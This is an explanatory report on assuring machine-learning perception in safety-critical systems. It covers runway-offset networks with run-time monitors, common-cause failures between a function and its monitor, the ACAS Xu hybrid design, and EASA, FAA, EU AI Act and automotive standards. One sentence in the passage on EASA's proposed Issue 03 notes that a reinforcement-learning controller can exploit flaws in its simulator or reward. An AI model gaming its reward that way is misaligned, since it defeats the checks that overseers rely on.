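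The slow command is a useful compromise between stopping and continuing at normal speed. If the aircraft brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and about 6 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. Slowing down also gives the network time to recover and the monitors' results time to become more certain, so the aircraft blocks the runway less often. To determine when to return to normal speed, the system uses another monitor that checks whether the camera image resembles the training data.

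To provoke errors, the team trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and had to taxi at 16:00, and another learned only from afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. Designers of runway networks worry about a similar problem, that a network will learn to rely on shadows as a shortcut. In the runs that Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

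The demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) classes it as an evaluation in simulation. The demonstration shows that the parts work together against a known defect, but it included too few runs to establish how often the monitors miss an error or stop an aircraft needlessly.

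Satellite navigation may be accurate enough to check that the aircraft stays on the taxiway without being accurate enough to steer by, so the aircraft could still need the network. But the network is most valuable when the satellite signal fails, and the preferred monitor depends on that same signal.

Most flight experience with run-time assurance concerns other functions. ASTM's example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control once the path is clear. The pilot is the unassured function, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the system contains no machine learning. Ancel (2024) describes drone flight tests in which the safety functions ran independently of an unassured autopilot and could start a contingency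 manoeuvre automatically or through the pilot. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) comes closer, using drones to demonstrate trained neural controllers for inspecting a spacecraft. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has also run tests with EASA on automated taxiing and runway safety.

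### When the aircraft cannot simply stop

A taxiing aircraft can halt within seconds, and an inertial sensor can guide it until it stops. On approach, an aircraft with enough fuel and working engines can go around, which gives it time to try again or use a different runway. In both cases the monitor can be cautious, but too many warnings would keep the aircraft from completing its taxi or landing.

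Just after touchdown, braking is not a complete fallback, because the aircraft also needs a second way of steering. An aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 30 seconds and 900 metres to stop, and it has to stay straight throughout. The inertial sensor in the earlier example would be 9 metres off by then. ASTM's definition covers both "fail safe" and "fail functional" fallbacks, but the second kind is much harder to provide. The crew can abandon a take-off up to a certain speed, but beyond it they generally have to continue, so the available fallback changes within a moment.

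A pilot can be the fallback if there is enough time. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a design for a learning autopilot in which a conventional fallback takes over first and the pilot can still disengage the autopilot or take the controls. But in the 13-metre example, a reaction time of one second was too long, and a pilot who has been watching a screen may need several seconds.

Some functions have no safe state. An artificial pancreas, one of the case studies by Phan and colleagues, doses insulin for people with diabetes. Giving too much insulin or stopping it for long is dangerous, so the simple controller has to keep dosing reasonably well with whatever measurements are still reliable.

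## Whether design and monitor fail independently

Hansson wanted each safety barrier to be independent of the one before it. The case for combining inherently safe design with run-time error detection depends on something similar. It has three premises:

- Good design makes the network wrong less often.
- The monitor catches some of the errors that remain.
- The monitor's misses don't fall mainly on the errors that the design lets through.

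It is easy to take the last premise for granted, although much of the calculated benefit comes from it.

### What a shared cause costs

The probability of an undetected error is the network's error rate multiplied by the monitor's miss rate. In the earlier example, the network is wrong on 1 image in 1,000 and the monitor misses 5% of wrong estimates, so 5 in 100,000 images produce an undetected error. This figure is exact only if the 5% is the miss rate for this network's own errors. Testers who measured it on deliberately induced errors, or on an older network's errors, have to assume that the monitor would miss the same share of this network's errors in flight.

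A common-cause failure, in which one cause makes the network and monitor fail together, violates that assumption. Suppose glare causes a tenth of the network's errors and also prevents the monitor from detecting them. In a million images, the monitor then misses all 100 glare errors and 5% of the other 900, or 45. This is 14.5 undetected errors per 100,000 images, almost three times as many as before. Halving the number of glare errors would lower the rate to 9.5, slightly below the 10 that would remain if the monitor caught all of the other 900.

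Improving the network can also make the monitor look worse. Suppose a better design removes nine tenths of the ordinary errors but none of those caused by glare:

| Per million images | Ordinary errors | Glare errors | Undetected errors | Monitor's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | 900 | 100 | 145 | 14.5% |
| Better network | 90 | 100 | 104.5 | 55% |

The network now makes 81% fewer errors, but undetected errors have fallen by only 28%, because the design mostly removed errors the monitor would have caught. A developer who multiplied the new error rate by the old miss rate would expect about 28 undetected errors per million images, roughly a quarter of the true number. Developers therefore have to measure the miss rate again whenever they change the network.

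### Programs written independently

Software engineers met the same problem in N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. The reliability argument assumes that the teams make different mistakes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again, now that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce.

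The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

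The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times.

One pair shows what this could mean for a monitor. A program from California failed on 97 tests, and a program from Virginia failed on 94 of the same tests, although it was right on 99.8% of the million. An engineer using the Virginia program as a check would have expected it to catch nearly every error, and it could have missed 97% of them. (The true figure may be lower. A failure meant any discrepancy among 241 results, so two programs that failed on the same test did not necessarily give the same wrong answer.)

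The shared mistakes came from how people think about the problem. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and they did not attribute the faults they examined to the specification.

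Diversity still helped a great deal. By their counts, an average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and an average pair failed together on 13. Pairing therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 50, compared with about 1,900 if the programs had failed independently.

The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming also criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Industrial experience is more favourable. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out that Airbus flight controls with diverse software had flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure. But such a record takes years to build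 up and doesn't show how reliable a new system is.

### Why separate work can still fail together

Littlewood and Rushby explain these results with two earlier models, one by Eckhardt and Lee and one by Littlewood and Miller. The key idea is that some inputs are harder than others. For an image x, let θ_A(x) be the probability that the network is wrong, and θ_B(x) the probability that the monitor would accept a wrong estimate. Even if the two are independent on every single image, the overall probability of an undetected error is

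E[θ_A·θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where E is the average over all images. The covariance term is positive when images that are hard for the network tend to be hard for the monitor as well.

Suppose the sun is low in 10% of images. The network is wrong on 0.55% of these and 0.05% of the others, or 0.1% overall. The three monitors below all have an average miss rate of 5%:

| Misses in low sun | Misses otherwise | Undetected errors per 100,000 images |
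|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5 |
| 32% | 2% | 18.5 |
| 0.5% | 5.5% | 2.75 |

The last monitor does better than independence would predict, because it is most reliable on the inputs where the network fails most often. Eckhardt and Lee modelled versions from the same development process. In that case θ_A and θ_B are the same function, so their covariance is a variance, which can't be negative. Littlewood and Miller allowed for different processes, so the covariance can be negative. This favours a monitor that has difficulty with different inputs, such as an inertial sensor that is unaffected by light, over a second camera network trained in the hope that it turns out different.

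Networks trained on the same images probably have more in common than Knight and Leveson's programmers, who shared only a specification. A network and its monitor can also fail together. In the runway-detection experiment by Dario and colleagues, heavy noise seems to have caused both the detector and the monitor that examined its internal features to fail. Valentin's runway model could fail the same way, because it computes the estimate, its uncertainty and the out-of-distribution warning from one set of encoders.

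Testing can reveal strong dependence but can't rule out the weak dependence that matters at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at those rates. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing a single component to the same standard.

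### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance for one kind of pair. They started from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of the system's two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was that the channel fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

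For the simple channel, B, they don't ask how often it fails. They ask how likely it is to be imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that would ever cause a critical failure. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
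4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it has no bearing on whether A fails on a particular demand.

If p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, then

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is one in 100, the bound is one in 100,000. The bound has no covariance term because the difficulty of a particular demand doesn't affect whether B contains any fault.

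However, assessors don't know either probability, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also be a reason to doubt B. Suppose an assessor considers two cases equally likely: p_A = 0.0002 with p_B = 0.002, or p_A = 0.0018 with p_B = 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is 64% higher than the product of the averages.

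Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by reserving a probability C for anything that could defeat both channels, and the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and conservative value for C, which gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the example. If both p_A and p_B fell to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay at about 10⁻⁵. Extremely low failure rates are therefore hard to justify this way.

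Another approach, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This needs no assumption about how the two doubts are related, but 15% is a lot of doubt for a critical function. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the work to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, and still treated dependence between an assessor's beliefs as a difficulty.

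For a monitored aircraft function, the corresponding bound on the rate of undetected failures is

M + F_A × p_B

where F_A is the failure rate of the complex function and M the rate of failures caused by anything it shares with the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby think that good engineering can make M very small, but an incident in 2005 shows how it can go wrong. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers and always relied on the healthier one. The one it had selected could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit did monitor the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The same mistaken idea of a "healthy" computer had disabled both the function and its monitor.

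### Why a learned monitor hardly qualifies

Littlewood and Rushby don't discuss learned monitors, but their conditions are very hard for such a monitor to meet. A channel can be claimed perfect only if it is simple or formally verified, preferably both, and a single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim. A detector that misses 5% of wrong estimates is known to be imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than p_A. The monitor may still be useful, but its developers still have to estimate a covariance.

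Even a simple monitor can be perfect only at checking the property its designers chose. A programmer can write the earlier check, that the estimated distances to the two sidelines add up to 45 metres, in a few lines and prove that it raises an alarm whenever the sum is wrong. But the check misses errors that shift both lines equally. Littlewood and Rushby say that the match between a monitored property and the event it stands for varies from case to case, so they treat it as a question of reliability, not perfection.

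This mismatch can account for most of the missed errors. If the network is wrong on 1 image in 1,000, and 4% of its errors shift both lines equally, the check misses 4 errors per 100,000 images even if its code is perfect. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the code is imperfect adds at most 0.1 missed errors per 100,000 images.

A poorly chosen property can also cause dangerous false alarms. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor was designed to reject such readings as implausible, attribute them to a data bus fault, and trigger a reset. It did so, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

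### When discarding style hides the warning

The two strategies can also work against each other. Valentin's design trains the content numbers to carry no information about style, such as the weather or the time of day. If the training succeeds completely, the content numbers have the same distribution in every style, and so does any alarm computed from them:

P(alarm | snow) = P(alarm | clear weather)

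A monitor that reads only these numbers therefore can't detect that the runway is covered in snow. This is harmless as long as the offset is right. But suppose the network was not trained on images of snow, and a snowbank shifts its estimate from 2 metres to 5. An offset of 5 metres is ordinary, so the monitor can't detect the error from the content numbers.

The monitor could instead read the style numbers, which Valentin's encoder keeps so that the decoder can redraw the image. It would then react to snow whether or not the snow affects the estimate. If 20,000 images show snow and the network is wrong on 5% of them, rejecting them all catches 1,000 errors but discards 19,000 good estimates. Developers can reduce the conflict by having the monitor check the style numbers for novelty and using evidence from a separate source, such as an inertial sensor, to decide whether the estimate is wrong.

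This conflict concerns changes in style. A monitor can still use an image's content to detect other problems. For example, the detector by Valentin and colleagues rejects images without recognisable runway features.

### A hybrid collision-avoidance system

The strategies fit together well in a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system whose neural networks have been a standard test of formal verification. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) describes a design that uses neural networks where proofs show that they agree with the original lookup tables, and uses the tables everywhere else.

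They divide the inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. For each box they use verification tools to check that

advisories the network can give ⊆ advisories the table gives

If the table gives "clear of conflict" and "weak left" for a box, the network may give either anywhere in that box, but never "strong right". A fast, approximate tool checks the easy boxes, and slower exact tools check the rest. In flight, a checking program finds the box that contains the current inputs. The system uses the network's advice if the network passed in that box, and otherwise uses the relevant part of the table.

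With both aircraft at fixed speeds, there are 304,000 boxes. In results presented by ANITI, four sets of networks passed in 84% to 94% of them. With varying speeds, there are almost 37 million boxes, and two sets passed in about 93%. The training method affects how practical these checks are. For the smaller problem, they took five days for the original networks, 17 hours for adversarially trained ones, and 26 minutes for ones built to limit their rate of change.

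This arrangement avoids the problem of dependence because the monitor only has to detect the region where a wrong answer is possible, which the developers worked out in advance, rather than the wrong answer itself. Under the proof's assumptions, the system has zero probability of accepting advice that the table forbids, however the network's errors are distributed. The checking program is also simple enough to support a claim that it is possibly perfect.

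The fallback is probably used at a higher rate during dangerous encounters than these percentages, because the boxes that were hard to verify lie where the system orders an avoidance manoeuvre. A faulty sensor could still give wrong input to the network, the checker and the table at once. The 2021 design also assumed fixed speeds that represent the worst case only "most of the time". Even if the system agrees with the table, it is only as safe as the table.

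Replacing the table altogether carries more risk. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) concluded this about an early network-only version. They also noted that most verification research had examined the networks in isolation.

A camera-based runway network can't use this method directly, because it has no trusted table of correct answers and nobody can divide all possible runway images into a manageable number of boxes.

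### Relying on the guard or on the network

Some engineers conclude that trust should rest mainly on simple monitors. Littlewood and Rushby argue this for conventional systems, and Rushby and Robin Bloomfield take a similar position on AI. If nobody can understand a network well enough to vouch for it, a developer can put the strongest evidence behind a small monitor that people can analyse. Aviation guidance cited by Littlewood and Rushby already suggests a similar arrangement, in which a function needing Level A assurance could combine a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor.

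The opposing view is that a poor network makes any monitor unusable. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy doesn't improve a system whose components are too unreliable, and the bound for monitored systems shows why. If p_B is 10⁻⁴ and the network and monitor share nothing, keeping undetected failures below 10⁻⁹ per hour requires a network that makes at most one dangerous error in 100,000 hours. At ten images a second, that is one error in 3.6 billion images. The bound is pessimistic because an imperfect monitor would still catch many errors, but a developer would need evidence to claim a lower failure rate.

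Even a perfect monitor can't fully make up for a bad network, because each intervention carries some risk. Suppose one go-around in a million leads to an accident. If the network's errors force a go-around on one approach in ten, those go-arounds cause one accident per 10 million approaches. If they force a go-around on only one approach in 10,000, the rate falls to one accident per 10 billion approaches.

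The case for putting the guard first is stronger where an undetected error could be catastrophic, because proving a few hundred lines of code correct is more realistic than proving a perception network correct. But this requires a guard with its own source of information and a safe fallback, and a network good enough that they are rarely needed. It also changes which network errors matter most. Developers who rely on the sideline check should concentrate on errors that shift both lines together, even if these are rare and correcting them barely changes the network's test score.

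## What standards and regulators require

Aviation has little written guidance for engineers who want to give priority to a run-time monitor with a backup. The most detailed guidance for learned systems is EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2, March 2024). It has 38 pages on learning assurance, which covers the data and the trained model, and two on safety risk mitigation, which is where a monitor with a backup belongs. Page counts are a crude measure, but the industry standard now in preparation also emphasizes learning assurance.

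### EASA's guidance for learned systems

EASA's demands depend partly on how much a system leaves to people. EASA (2026) describes four levels. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information with no link to any decision. Level 1 supports a person, Level 2 acts automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 runs with little or no human intervention. The runway network would be at Level 1 if it only displayed the offset to a pilot, and at Level 2 if an autopilot steered by it while a pilot supervised. Issue 2 of EASA's guidance covers Levels 1 and 2, and only for machine learning. EASA partly applied the guidance to several examples, including a camera-based landing aid studied with Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing.

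The core of the guidance is a W-shaped process, which EASA developed in a joint report with Daedalean. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, EASA adds a second V for data and training. For the runway network, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Write requirements for the machine-learning constituent (the model plus the code that prepares its inputs and outputs) and define its ODD.
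2. Collect and label images, check them against quality requirements, and keep the test images separate.
3. Train the network and measure its performance and robustness on independent images.
4. Convert the trained model into the version that will run on board, and show that the conversion hasn't made it worse.
5. Install it and test the whole system against the requirements.

The fourth step has no equivalent in ordinary software. Developers train a network on powerful computers and may then have to compress it for a small processor on board. Even slight rounding can matter, because an error of one pixel can change a calculated offset by metres. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers can check this only after integrating the software and hardware.

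EASA doesn't prescribe an architecture, but it wants developers and certifiers to understand the model well enough to justify its behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention two ways to achieve this: choosing a more interpretable architecture, or adding techniques such as heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the answer. Only the first resembles inherently safe design. A heatmap can highlight the runway correctly even when the model's estimate of the offset is several metres wrong.

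In operation, the system must check that its inputs stay inside the ODD, in both range and distribution, and inform the user when they don't. Altitude and time of day are easy to check. Checking whether an image resembles the training distribution is much harder because it requires OOD detection. The system must also record data for accident investigations and later safety reviews.

Under Issue 2, applicants plan the other activities before judging whether too much risk would remain. If so, they add a further protective layer, such as a monitor that switches from the network to a conventional backup. A developer could hardly justify leaving this layer out for a camera network that steers an aircraft, so it would make more sense to design it at the start.

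### Objectives without agreed methods

EASA's objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, but the simple bound calculated earlier was uninformative for a large network. Bezzecchi and colleagues say applicants typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis. Testing will probably provide most of the evidence.

EASA's definition of learning assurance leaves a similar gap. It requires "an adequate level of confidence" and "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities", but gives no numbers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that learning assurance depends on the ODD but that developers have received no further guidance on how to define one, and proposes its own method. For the runway network, a vague ODD affects every later step. If it includes "wet runways"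 without specifying how wet, nobody can tell whether the test images cover them.

EASA described Issue 2 as a first set of usable objectives and did not claim that it was definitive or detailed guidance. The agency planned to complete the methods using research, experience from certification projects and industry standards. It set up the MLEAP research project for this purpose, covering generalisation, data completeness and robustness.

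Leaving out a universal error limit also makes sense, because an error rate that is acceptable for a display that supplements a pilot's lookout would be unacceptable for an autopilot. DO-178C doesn't set a failure rate for software either, but it defines when developers have done enough, for example when their tests have reached the required structural coverage. Under Issue 2, an applicant has to agree with EASA on what is enough for each project, usually through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the project will deal with a new or disputed requirement.

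### The EU AI Act and EASA's proposed rules

The concept papers are not binding, but EASA is using them to write rules that the EU AI Act requires. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI according to risk. For high-risk systems, Chapter III, Section 2 requires risk management, good data, documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, and suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements mainly concern design, though logs and human oversight also matter during operation. The Act lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust.

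Aircraft and car makers will have to comply with sector rules that reflect the EU AI Act, instead of applying its Section 2 directly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take the Section 2 requirements into account, and other articles do the same for vehicle approval.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply directly from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products such as lifts. The European Commission proposed simplifying the Act in 2025. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the resulting amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay makes little direct difference to aircraft and car makers, whose duties depend on when their own sectors' rules appear.

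For aviation, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from data. It was still a proposal by September 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

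EASA's terms of reference for this work use Issue 2 as the basis. The gaps in Issue 2 could therefore become gaps in the rules, unless EASA fills them in the acceptable means of compliance it plans to develop alongside. These are methods an applicant can follow without negotiating an alternative.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable. Taken literally, this would rule out an end-to-end runway network however well it performed. EASA is less strict, expecting additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk when nobody can fully understand a model.

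EASA also wants authorities to ask how an applicant will detect falling performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This tracking would supplement run-time error detection.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, goes beyond both Issue 2 and the NPA by covering reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, often in simulation. Reviewers have to examine both the simulator and the reward, since a controller can exploit a flaw in either, and they have no fixed set of labelled images to check for completeness.

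The fallback matters more at Level 3 because EASA includes operations in which the human user is remote or absent. If a monitor rejects the network's estimate in such an operation, it can't alert a pilot on board. The fallback has to work automatically or through a radio link, which can itself fail.

### The industry standard and the FAA's objection

Applicants could avoid some case-by-case negotiation if both authorities accepted one industry standard, as they did with DO-178C. SAE and EUROCAE have been writing ED-324/ARP6983 for this purpose. In August 2025, they presented its seventh draft, which was then going through ballots and open consultation (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The first issue covers supervised learning with frozen models, up to assurance Level C, but not information security or human factors. Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the publication date, but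 the target has since moved to December 2026.

They also report that both authorities have reservations. EASA worries that the standard may come too late for its rules. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering air traffic management as well as aircraft, and to reflect a wide range of industry practice.

The FAA's objection is more fundamental. It thinks the standard concentrates too much on how developers work and too little on the model they install. The FAA wants applicants to write requirements, and supply evidence, for six characteristics of the deployed system:

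- **Precision**: how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
- **Behaviour**: what the model does inside its ODD and outside it.
- **Expected error**: a statistical measure of error when the model is used for prediction.
- **Confidence**: a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is.
- **Sensitivity**: how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
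- **Data completeness**: whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Several of these correspond to techniques already described. A Lipschitz bound limits sensitivity, a calibrated interval expresses confidence, and a monitor can handle behaviour outside the ODD. The FAA's objection seems fair, since a team can follow every step of the W and still train a network that relies on shadows. But no feasible test campaign on the installed network can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A careful process can't demonstrate that rate either, though it can give an assessor some reason to believe that good test results weren't just luck.

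The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* contains principles but no detailed certification rules for design or operation. The FAA wants to use existing methods wherever they work, begin with low-risk functions, and treat systems that keep learning in service separately from those with frozen weights. EASA has tried to write guidance before approving applications, whereas the FAA expects general guidance to come from individual projects.

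### Whether a monitor can lower the network's level

ED-324 will initially cover networks only up to Level C, and EASA will at first accept only networks below Levels A and B. A network that steers an aircraft could need Level A, so its developers have to find out whether a monitor can lower the level required of the network.

ARP4754B, the current edition of the standard for aircraft systems, allows something like this. Engineers look for sets of components that would all have to go wrong to cause a given failure. If the components are independent, they don't all need the highest level:

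| Effect of the failure | One component alone | Two independent components |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A and C, or B and B |
| Hazardous | B | B and D, or C and C |

The lower level is available only if an error in that component alone wouldn't require a higher one. For example, a wrong offset might be catastrophic if undetected but lead to a harmless go-around if the monitor catches it. With a Level A monitor, the network could then be at Level C, the highest that EASA initially accepts. If the undetected error were only hazardous, a Level B monitor might allow a Level D network. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a network can meet every Level D objective.

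It is less clear whether the machine-learning documents permit this. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA allows no reduction "simply because an ML component is a subset of a larger system". The more natural reading is that being a small part of a system doesn't by itself justify a lower level, but an independent monitor may still justify one at the outset. Once the network has its level, developers must meet that level in full. ED-324 fits this reading, since it leaves system-level safety assessment largely unchanged. A strict reading would block the arrangement, so an applicant should get EASA's agreement before relying on it.

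ARP4754B divides independence into two parts. Two components' functions must be different enough that one wrong requirement doesn't affect both, and their development must be separate enough that one mistake doesn't end up in both. A check based on an inertial sensor could meet these conditions, but a second network trained on the same images probably couldn't, because a gap in the images would affect both networks.

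However, the levels don't measure how many errors a monitor catches. A sideline check that met every Level A objective would still miss errors that shift both lines equally. At the rates assumed earlier, it would miss about 1.4 wrong estimates an hour. If those errors were large or persistent, the system would be unacceptable for landing even though its combination of levels was correct.

Engineers treat a wrong result from conventional software as a sign of a development mistake that they can find and correct. A neural network gives some wrong results even when its developers made no identifiable mistake. Its safety assessment therefore needs numerical limits on the rates of wrong estimates and missed alarms, in addition to the assurance levels.

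### What the aviation authorities have agreed to so far

Collins Aerospace's Level D network, which recommends cruising altitudes, is the closest thing to a completed case. Collins first gave the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, ODD, training data, training procedure, and test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved Issue Paper, its usual tool for novel questions in a single project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the method applies to several of the FAA's minimum performance standards for equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network was a small part of a larger program.

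PilotEye, developed by Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne, is a more demanding test. It uses cameras and neural networks to find other aircraft, including drones and gliders that don't transmit their position. Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes* says that Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft type, with EASA validating the work at the same time. The certification basis is again specific to the project, through an FAA Issue Paper and an EASA Certification Review Item that Daedalean dates to April 2022.

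AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported that the authorities had completed two of four audits by June 2025. These audits normally cover planning, development, verification and final review, in that order, so the verification audit had probably not yet been completed. The companies were aiming for Level C and expected certification by the end of the year. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri of the magazine *Vertical* that the company had developed a certification method with both authorities.

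In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA reported that no authority had certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, thought that a system warning of runway overruns might be certified first and a traffic detection system second, both within 12 months. The expected approval date for PilotEye, a traffic detection system, later moved to early 2026, but there seems to have been no public report of its approval by October 2026.

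Even approval of PilotEye would be weak evidence that the runway network could be approved. PilotEye adds to the pilot's lookout, so if it misses an aircraft the pilot may still see it, provided pilots don't start looking outside less. An autopilot that steers by a wrong offset has no such protection unless its designers add it. PilotEye does resemble the runway network in that it has to interpret camera images in the open sky, so approval would show that an authority had accepted a particular set of evidence for that kind of input.

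### Road vehicles and general functional safety

Carmakers have more standards to choose from, though none is law by itself. The oldest, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs, and how easily the driver or others could control it. These ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding.

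ISO 26262 lets developers divide a safety requirement between independent components, much as ARP4754B does. They can split an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B, or assign ASIL D to a monitor and develop the network under ordinary quality management. Under the second option, the network faces weaker requirements than in aviation, where it would still need Level C. However, each component must be able to meet the original safety requirement alone, so a monitor that misses 4% of dangerous errors would be a poor basis for such a split.

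ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a network can overlook a pedestrian in smoke while every component works as designed. ISO 21448 covers such hazards. In its terms, the network's weakness is a functional insufficiency and the smoke is a triggering condition. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then try to make the known hazards acceptably rare, and use tests and road driving to find unknown ones.

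The developers also have to choose targets for this testing. If they accept at most one dangerous misjudgement per 10 million kilometres, then by the 3/n rule they need about 30 million representative kilometres without one to support that figure with 95% confidence. If they then retrain the network, the earlier results don't apply directly to the new version, and reusing them requires an argument about how similar the two networks are.

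ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. UL 4600 covers autonomous vehicles as a whole. ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 come from general functional safety and are meant for many industries.

| Document | Asks of the design | Asks at run time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | More rigorous development for higher ASILs | Detect faults and reach a safe state | Second edition, 2018 |
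| ISO 21448 | Find and reduce functional insufficiencies | Watch for new hazards in service | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the AI component and its data | Measures to keep the AI safe in operation | Published 2024 |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole vehicle | Indicators of whether the case still holds | Third edition, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advice on desirable properties and suitable methods | Advice on supervision and backups | Published 2024 |
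| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements that build on TR 5469 | Requirements that build on TR 5469 | Still in draft in 2025 |

TR 5469 separates AI that carries out a safety function from AI that only affects one indirectly, which helps determine how much evidence a network needs. For example, a network might steer a warehouse robot while a conventional laser scanner cuts the power when a person comes close. The scanner performs the safety function. The network still matters, because frequent steering errors would make the robot depend on the scanner more often, but its developers don't have to prove that it recognises people. No equally simple device can detect a wrong offset on a runway and immediately make the aircraft safe.

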